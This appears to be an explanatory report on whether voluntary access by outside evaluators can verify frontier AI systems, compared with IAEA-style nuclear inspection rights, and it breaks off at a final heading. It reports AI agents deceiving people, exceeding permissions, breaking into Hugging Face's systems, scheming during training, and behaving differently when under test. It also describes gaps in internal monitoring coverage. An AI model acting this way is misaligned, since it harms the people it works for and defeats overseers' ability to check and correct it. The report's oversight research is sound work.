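# Whether voluntary external access can verify AI systems, compared with legal rights of access

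## What outside evaluators are asked to verify, and by what access

In an external evaluation of frontier AI, outsiders examine the most capable AI models and the companies that train them. Most of these evaluations depend on permission from the developer, the company that trains and runs the model. The developer chooses who gets access, what they see and for how long, and can usually restrict or end that access without legal penalty. Evaluators, companies and governments disagree about what evaluators can establish through voluntary access and what a legal right of access would add.

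Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on servers they control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect it, but outsiders can examine a closed model only through the access its developer provides.

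Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to an estimate by the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI agents can do on their own, SecureBio tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, and Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Britain has a government testing body, the AI Security Institute, and the United States has a much smaller one inside the Department of Commerce, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, and no one in the US government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.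 Commercial firms came later. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies.

Measuring a model is different from verifying a claim about it, though one test can serve both purposes. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the figure a company gives for the computing power it used in training. Verification needs evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word alone, which can be difficult to get under voluntary arrangements. Suppose a developer says its new model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen, and an evaluator puts 500 biology questions to the model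 and reports the score. The score bears on the claim only if the evaluator also knows that the developer went on to release this same model, and whether a filter sat between the model and the questions. The developer usually supplies those facts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of the forms that access can take, mentions a small case of this kind, in which OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation may well have helped METR interpret its own results, but it still rested on OpenAI's word.

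Examinations vary in how much they depend on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the most rigorous practice at the start of 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

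### Capability, propensity and practice

A capability is something a model can do when a competent person tries to draw it out, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A model that has a capability may still fail a test because the developer trained it to refuse, a separate filter blocked the answer, or the evaluator prompted it badly. A test through the public product measures the model and its safeguards together. Evaluators therefore want a version without the safeguards (a "helpful-only" model), and preferably the means to train it further, because they worry about what a determined misuser could eventually extract. Developers frequently give CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Even with this access,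 one success proves that a model has the capability, but repeated failures do not prove that it lacks the capability, because a better method might have worked.

A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice, for instance whether it admits that it failed at a task or pretends to have finished. Removing the model's protections would spoil this test, because its safety training is part of what the evaluator wants to observe. Evaluators are helped by access to the raw chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before its answer), transcripts of real use, and checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Testing only the finished model may not be enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else,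 can increase partway through training and then leave no visible trace in the released version.

A model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere if it recognises that it is, or may be, under test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. During one stretch of training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model voiced it rose from 2% to over 20%. Even without this problem, results depend on which situations the evaluator thought to try, because a propensity is a rate across situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions that extend much beyond the test settings, though he also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

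Evaluators who verify a developer's practices check whether it monitors its AI agents, contains them during tests and reports incidents as it says it does. They cannot establish this by questioning the model. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that outside researchers examined that system in the summer of 2026 and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring at all. They could not have produced this estimate with access to the model alone. A statement that a company "monitors its agents" would be true at either end of that range, despite the large difference in coverage.

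Judgements about risk usually need all three. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a version of the same division. In a "rogue deployment", AI agents operate without people's knowledge or permission. METR assessed whether agents inside four companies were able to start one, whether they had any reason to, and whether the companies' controls gave them the chance. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. If METR had tested only capability, it could not have judged whether the agents were inclined to try or whether anybody would have noticed.

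### Kinds of access

Evaluators can have three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, a biologist might type in questions about handling a dangerous virus and grade the replies. Charnock and colleagues also classify access to the helpful-only model, the raw chain of thought and the option to switch off safety filters as black-box, because in each case the evaluator still sees only what the model outputs. Evaluators with black-box access can therefore differ greatly in what they are able to find.

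Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or a limited power to alter it. In the simplest case, the evaluator sees the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model produces a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but one who can see the probabilities can read 0.0001 from a single query. Permission to fine-tune the model (train it further) on data the evaluator chooses is also grey-box access, and can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting does not.

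White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's weights and internal activity. An evaluator might record the activity inside a model while it gives true and false answers, build a detector from the difference, and run the detector on answers that might be dishonest. Charnock and colleagues expect this depth of access to give the most accurate results. They also rate it the riskiest to grant, because the same data could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. They suggest that evaluators work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

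None of this lets an evaluator check the developer's practices, which requires access to documents, staff and live systems. An evaluator can read an incident log to see how quickly anyone reviewed past alarms, and can ask an engineer who runs the monitoring which agents it leaves out and why. The evaluator can also send test traffic through the live system to see whether the monitor detects it, which is the only one of these checks that does not depend on somebody's description. An embedded assessment combines all three kinds of access, giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's, usually on site. In the summer 2026 review at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each, who saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, but under escort and on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External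 evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Such access is recent and still rare. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, often no better than an ordinary user's. They also found that evaluators mainly examined models and seldom examined how companies manage risk.

### From pledges to site visits

The voluntary system began with general promises. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) committed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments did not specify who the experts would be or what they would see. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration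 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Later that year leading developers made a similar pledge to the new British institute. According to Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had allowed testing before release.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, which was to receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The full agreements were not published, and Haven noted that the announcement gave no consequence for ignoring what the testers found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, with early access to the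 company's ChatGPT Agent, found two new security flaws in it and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

During 2026 nonprofits took over the deeper evaluation work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its risk report, along with raw chains of thought and a wide range of unpublished information. In March a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the work inside OpenAI followed in July and August. Both companies have since promised to host embedded assessments. In June the administration stopped the American government centre from publishing its assessments, Transformer reported. By November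 the centre had been renamed CAISSI and still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). On September 29 six companies signed further voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

### Three views of what access can do

One reading of this history is that voluntary access is enough. Developers have given more access each year without being compelled to, evaluators have found real flaws, and a cooperative developer can arrange access faster than a legislature can define it. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, says its voluntary work with the two government institutes has led to practical improvements in security.

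Others hold that only a legal right of access is enough, because a company that invites evaluators in chooses what they see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The most common comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it has and where, and the inspectors test that declaration under a binding agreement, with consequences if the state refuses them. They do this at sites that hold many industrial and military secrets, so the example interests people who hear from AI companies that secrecy rules out inspection.

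A more pessimistic view is that no access, voluntary or legal, can prove that an AI system lacks certain properties. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a model's tendency to deceive. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe no one is watching. This view does not settle the disagreement between the other two, since someone who fully accepts it may still want inspectors with legal powers to check a developer's practices, which leave logs, code and witnesses.

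## The case for relying on voluntary access

Defenders of voluntary access point mainly to the access it has already produced. During 2026, evaluators questioned engineers, read internal code and tested models unavailable to customers, each time because a company had agreed to let them. Statutes rarely require that much access. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, note that California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, by default every three months. Officials can learn the developer's conclusions from these summaries, but an evaluator working inside the company can investigate whether those conclusions are right.

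Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, put the case briefly in November 2026: "The more access reviewers have, the clearer a picture they can form". His statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was a response to METR's report on the pace of development at Anthropic. Developers also have selfish reasons to want reviewers to have a clear picture. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator who finds a weakness before it leads to such an incident may save the developer that expense.

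Voluntary arrangements can also begin quickly. Anthropic's chief executive promised to host evaluators on September 12, 2026, and by the middle of October METR had employee-level access there, apparently with a team of six, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Once evaluators have signed contracts and know the systems, they could start on a new incident within days. The terms can also change during a review. OpenAI let a planned two-day review of the Hugging Face incident run to six days so that the evaluators could follow up gaps in their data. According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, but kept probing and found that an attacker could use them.

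Any later law would need inspectors who know what to ask for. A legislature that had acted in 2024 would probably have required tests of finished models before release, because that was what evaluators did then. For the risk of models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, METR has since come to think that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR had done both kinds of assessment before it published this view. A law written around the earlier practice would have been hard to change.

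### How an embedded assessment works

An embedded assessment starts with an agreement on scope and access. Charnock and colleagues define employee-like access as the access an internal risk assessor would have or, depending on the question, that of a senior alignment researcher, who studies how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. The developer grants further requests by default and gives the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. Nobody can list in advance everything an investigation will need, so the rule for new requests may matter as much as the access agreed at the start.

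The evaluators then gather evidence from infrastructure, staff and documents. Suppose a developer claims that a person reviews every serious alarm about its AI agents within four hours. The incident log supports the claim, because each alarm in it has a reviewer's name and a time. But an engineer mentions in an interview that an automatic filter discards alarms it classes as duplicates, so the evaluators run 50 harmless imitations of bad behaviour through the live system. A person reviews 38 of them within four hours, but the other 12 never reach anyone. The evaluators would have confirmed the claim if they had seen only the log, and they might not have thought to test the filter without the interview.

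Each source has weaknesses that the others can partly make up for. Documents may describe tests that used weak attacks or covered only part of a system. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, and may tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. But they may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to a channel the evaluators cannot see. Direct testing takes time because evaluators must first learn an unfamiliar system, and live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues conclude that most assessments will need all three sources.

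Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators examine at least three things: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout training and use. To check alignment, evaluators would test checkpoints from different stages of training. They would also test a random sample of the training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, to find any that a model can win by cheating. Finally, they would ask technical staff whether today's alignment methods will still work on the models expected in three, six and twelve months. No test of a current model can answer that question, and the people best able to answer it work for the developer. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the restrictions on agents.

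Developers may also agree to access more readily if evaluators work on site. Remote access to a model's internals requires sending credentials over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might copy the weights or remove safety controls. On site, the developer can supervise evaluators and check what they take out. Evaluators will overhear information unrelated to their task, but a contract can bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Charnock and colleagues observe that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

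At the end of the evaluation, the evaluators share their findings with the developer, which can correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluators keep control of the text and say whether the deletions affect their conclusions. A named senior employee is responsible for the company's response, and serious disputes go to the board. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators publish at least quarterly.

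### The commitments of autumn 2026

Until recently, developers promised external evaluation in looser terms. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provided for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's policy provided for it when "available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its member firms' practice in *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, supplement a developer's expertise and add independence of method. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the judgement to the developer.

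The commitments of September 2026 went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Hosting evaluators was the part of his plan that Anthropic could carry out alone. He wrote that the company already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights this concession. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei proposed to give evaluators desks, badges, company laptops, permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams, and direct access to employees. The evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei compared the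 arrangement to bank supervision, in which the regulator's staff work alongside the bank's own.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators with employee-level access the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right," without committing to anything specific. Microsoft's Satya Nadella signalled general support. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and copy one another's good practices. In a passage of his November follow-up quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He wrote that those companies then usually took an interest in the practice. Altman's quick reply fits this account,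 although publicly promising access is much easier than providing it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce, endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for making them credible. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. They should have no significant commercial ties to the developer they assess, and no payment or other reward that depends on what they find. These conditions guard against developers cutting unwelcome findings and evaluators omitting them for fear of losing business.

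Anthropic's first appointment fits poorly with the condition on commercial ties. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose Accenture, an existing business partner, and will pay for the work, which Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead. Anthropic was also discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. METR comes closer to the forum's standard because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models.

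Editorial control was harder to settle. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's position appeared to have moved three days later, when it told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic disputed that the sources' account applied to all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports.

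OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will use training data, checkpoints and records of flagged behaviour to test four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said such access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

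The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that their pilots are short, they cannot read the company's internal messages, and they may speak only to certain staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same complaint more harshly. However, OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

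### Unwelcome findings

Voluntary access has led to published criticism, which suggests that companies don't invite evaluators only to collect praise. In May 2026, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's own risk reports, and Anthropic shared unpublished material with METR for the review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

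Much of the problem was an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The wider argument also had a gap, because AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, and that too could contribute to a catastrophe. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

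METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but did not find that the company had hidden a danger. The criticism was still useful, because a reader who knew only that an outside group agreed the risk was very low would have overestimated how well Anthropic had shown it. METR also published its original review beside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company first got wrong.

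METR's risk report on four developers found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. The companies had privately reported some of the incidents behind this unfavourable finding, and they let METR publish without their approval. They also supplied facts about how their models work that METR called crucial: none of their most capable models could carry out a long chain of dependent steps without writing out its reasoning. METR relied on this in judging that monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work. That judgement also rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable, so cooperation gave METR both evidence and more assertions to rely on.

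During an on-site exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. Anthropic fixed one of them within a day.

### South Africa's invitation to inspectors

One of the best-known successes of nuclear inspection, in South Africa, depended heavily on access that the government offered voluntarily. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s and took them apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Under the safeguards agreement it signed that September, it had to declare its nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check it, but it did not have to explain what the material had been for. In March 1993, after inspectors had been at work for more than a year, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had once had nuclear weapons. His government then invited the IAEA to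 go beyond the agreement, with access to former weapons sites, old records and people who had worked on the programme.

The agency added nuclear weapons specialists to its team. The inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, and compared the estimate with the stock South Africa had declared. They examined the dismantling records and the surviving weapon parts, and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. In September 1993 the agency reported that its findings were consistent with the programme South Africa had described, and that it had found no sign of undeclared material or usable weapon components. It could not rule out every small discrepancy, because estimates of a plant's output over many years always carry some error.

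The inspectors could check South Africa's account against production records that plant operators had written years earlier for their own purposes, so they did not have to rely on the government's goodwill. Falsifying the history would have meant making those records agree with the uranium still in store and with many people's memories. The government also had reason to be candid, since it had given up the weapons and wanted to end the country's isolation. Officials had destroyed much of the technical documentation on weapon design before the announcement, but the inspectors could account for the uranium without it.

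A developer's training logs and agent transcripts could serve the same purpose as the plant records. The motives are less similar, because South Africa opened a programme it had already ended, while an AI developer would be opening one that its income depends on while racing its competitors. South Africa's invitation also built on a binding agreement that already required it to declare its uranium. The case is therefore better evidence that voluntary cooperation can add to a legal right of access than that it can replace one.

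### Inviting evaluators only for good news

A developer that decides when to invite scrutiny may pick times when it expects to do well. Suppose a company knows that three of its ten monitoring systems are weak, and asks evaluators to examine five of the others. All five reports may be honest and favourable, but a reader would be wrong to take them as typical of the company. Charnock and colleagues accept that one-off reviews carry this risk. Developers also turn evaluators away. Three days before Amodei published his promise, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The company may have had reasons other than fear of the result, but outsiders could not tell.

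The reply is that a standing commitment removes much of this choice. A developer that promises "ongoing access", as Amodei did, decides once, before it knows what the evaluators will find. If the evaluators publish every quarter, they report on bad quarters too, and if both sides have agreed that a serious incident triggers an investigation, the developer cannot delay it until a better moment. Critics can also compare a developer's later terms with its public promise. Commentators compared OpenAI's November terms with Altman's pledge within a day of the terms' publication, which they could not have done if he had promised evaluation "when feasible". The reply is weaker for OpenAI's current agreements than for Anthropic's promise, because short pilots let the company decide each time whether to run another. Either company could still end its arrangement without legal penalty.

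Also, a developer can only steer evaluators away from faults it knows about. Anthropic could not have directed METR away from weaknesses in its monitoring that nobody at the company had noticed, which helps explain why invited evaluators keep reporting findings that developers don't welcome. Voluntary access is well suited to finding what a cooperative developer has missed, but much less suited to catching a developer that knows what it wants to hide and can keep evaluators away from it.

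Amodei does not consider voluntary access sufficient. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation first, then Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them.

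## The case for a legal right of access, as in nuclear inspection

Anthropic can withdraw the access that Amodei promised, whether under him or a later leader. Supporters of a legal right of access argue that if a developer can narrow or stop an examination, the examination covers only what the developer is willing to show and cannot rule out problems elsewhere. They conclude that verification needs a right of access that the company under examination cannot revoke.

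The case for a legal right of access applies even to honest developers. A company may agree to an evaluation in good faith in March and regret it in May, when a rival is about to release a better model. Evaluators are most inconvenient once they have found the first signs of a serious problem, which is also when further access would be most useful. Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI reads a transcript in which an AI agent deletes part of a log, and an engineer then mentions that colleagues argued about it for days in internal messages. OpenAI's current terms exclude those messages, so the evaluator could ask for an exception but not insist on one.

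Refusals are also hard to interpret when access is voluntary, because companies with nothing to hide refuse too, to save money or protect trade secrets. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of developers with nothing to hide would refuse a certain request, compared with 60% of those with something to hide. A refusal then only doubles the odds that the developer is hiding something. Now suppose a law penalises refusal, so that only 2% of developers with nothing to hide refuse, compared with 40% of those with something to hide. A refusal now multiplies the odds by 20. The law also lets evaluators inspect many places they would otherwise never have seen.

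An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation to return may soften its report without being asked. METR has kept its access after publishing findings that developers did not welcome, so this pressure is evidently not overwhelming. But outsiders cannot see what evaluators leave out, and an inspector with a legal right to return has less reason to leave anything out.

A contract could provide some of the security of a legal right of access. A developer could agree to two years of access and to pay damages if it refused a request, which would be a stronger commitment than a promise on its website. But the developer and the evaluator could still amend the contract, and the public, which has the largest interest in the result, would have no say. Inspectors could not so easily give up powers that come from a law or treaty.

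### The safeguards agreement

Nuclear inspection is the best-developed system of this kind. Its legal basis is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Every member that does not have nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, normally within 18 months of starting negotiations. These agreements follow a model the IAEA published in 1972, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). They are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities.

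In the first paragraph of the agreement, the state commits to accepting safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in those activities, anywhere under its control. Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material includes plutonium and enriched uranium, which are much closer to use in a weapon. The second paragraph gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to make sure that safeguards apply to all of this material. During the negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspection to material that the state had reported, but the other negotiators rejected this. The agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the treaty.

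The state then declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each facility, and for a new facility it must do this before any nuclear material arrives. After that, it reports changes every month and keeps its records for at least five years. If it has reason to think that material has gone missing, it must send a special report, normally within 72 hours.

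Inspectors check these reports mainly by material accounting, which works like a stocktake. The state divides its facilities into areas where operators can measure everything that enters or leaves. Suppose one area starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. The books should show 520 kg. If operators and inspectors then measure 518 kg, the difference of 2 kg is the "material unaccounted for":

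material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

A difference of 2 kg between the books and the stock does not prove theft, because every measurement carries some error. The IAEA must therefore state the limits of accuracy along with the figure. If the combined error could be 3 kg either way, the 2 kg difference is consistent with measurement error alone, though somebody could still have removed a small amount.

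An operator who secretly removed 10 kg of nuclear material would have to falsify several records at once. Inspectors may take their own measurements, obtain duplicate samples and check the instruments. They seal containers and install cameras so they don't have to remeasure the same material at every visit. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the agency also checks that a shipment of nuclear material reaches its destination and appears in the receiving country's reports. A state would therefore need a foreign accomplice to hide a diversion behind a false export.

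The agreement provides for three types of inspection.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the initial report and later changes, and material entering or leaving the country | Wherever the initial report, or inspections connected with it, indicate nuclear material; for transfers, the places the state has notified | One week; 24 hours for transfers |
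| Routine | To check that reports match records, and that material is where the state says it is | "Strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed, and the accounting and operating records | One week; 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; none for some visits, which the IAEA picks at random |
| Special | To follow up a special report, or a case where the state's information is inadequate | Further places or information, after consultation with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

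The agreement also limits the inspectors. Routine inspections at a reactor may take no more than 50 person-days a year. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium has an E of 400, so inspectors may spend up to 600 person-days there each year. Smaller plants of this type have a maximum of 450. The IAEA must keep actual inspection time to the minimum it needs. The state may also object to individual inspectors, but if repeated objections impede the work, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can take up the matter.

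Special inspections show how much the right of access depends on what happens after a disagreement. The IAEA must first consult the state, and the text provides for extra access "in agreement with the State". The state's answer is not final, though, because either side can take a dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. In an urgent case, the IAEA's Board can call on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration has begun.

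The Board's other power, to report a state to the United Nations Security Council, may matter more. The Board can use it if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material to weapons, as it did with North Korea in 1993. The IAEA does not have to prove that a diversion took place, so a state that keeps inspectors away from the evidence cannot defend itself by pointing out that they have found none. No voluntary arrangement for AI works like this. An evaluator who could not verify a developer's claim can publish that fact if the terms allow it, but nobody has to act on it.

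### The Additional Protocol

For about twenty years inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared, even though the safeguards agreements covered all material. In 1991 they learned that Iraq, which had such an agreement, had been running a secret weapons programme. The next year the IAEA's Board affirmed that the agency must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. But inspectors had few ways to look beyond the declared plants apart from the special inspection, which amounted to a public expression of distrust.

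The Board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the text. The Protocol requires a state to declare much more than its nuclear material. The state must describe every building on each nuclear site, with a map, and report its uranium mines, its factories for specialised equipment, its exports of such equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also declare government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and the state must update most of it each May.

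These declarations help because a false statement in one place is likely to conflict with a true one elsewhere. A secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Suppose a state declares a workshop that has made parts for 5,000 centrifuges, an enrichment plant that contains 3,000, and no exports. The Protocol entitles inspectors to investigate what happened to the parts for the other 2,000, although the discrepancy alone does not show that a secret plant exists.

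IAEA inspectors' rights under "complementary access" depend on the location. On a declared nuclear site, the state must let them into any place they select to check for undeclared material and activities. At other locations the state has declared, such as a centrifuge workshop, inspectors need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. They may also name any other location in the country and ask to take environmental samples there. The state's duty is weaker outside nuclear sites, where a state that is "unable to provide such access" must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, for instance at an adjacent location.

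The IAEA normally gives a state at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons. If inspectors are already on a site for another purpose, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The shorter notice makes it harder for the state to empty a room before inspectors arrive. Officials may accompany the inspectors, provided they do not delay them. If the IAEA has a question, it must usually let the state explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. States may ask for limits on access to protect secrets, known as managed access, but these must not prevent inspectors from answering their question.

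Environmental sampling gives inspectors evidence independent of the state's records. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the particles the cloth picks up. Processing uranium scatters tiny particles that are hard to remove completely, and their composition shows how enriched the material was. If a plant's operator says it has only ever enriched uranium to 4%, particles enriched to 60% contradict the claim. Sampling a wide area to look for a plant at an unknown location still needs separate approval from the Board.

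The extra rights change what the IAEA is prepared to conclude. According to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA concluded for 2024 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. For 61 others in that group, it reached this conclusion only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared. None of the 45 states with only a comprehensive agreement received the broader conclusion.

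### Consenting once and consenting every time

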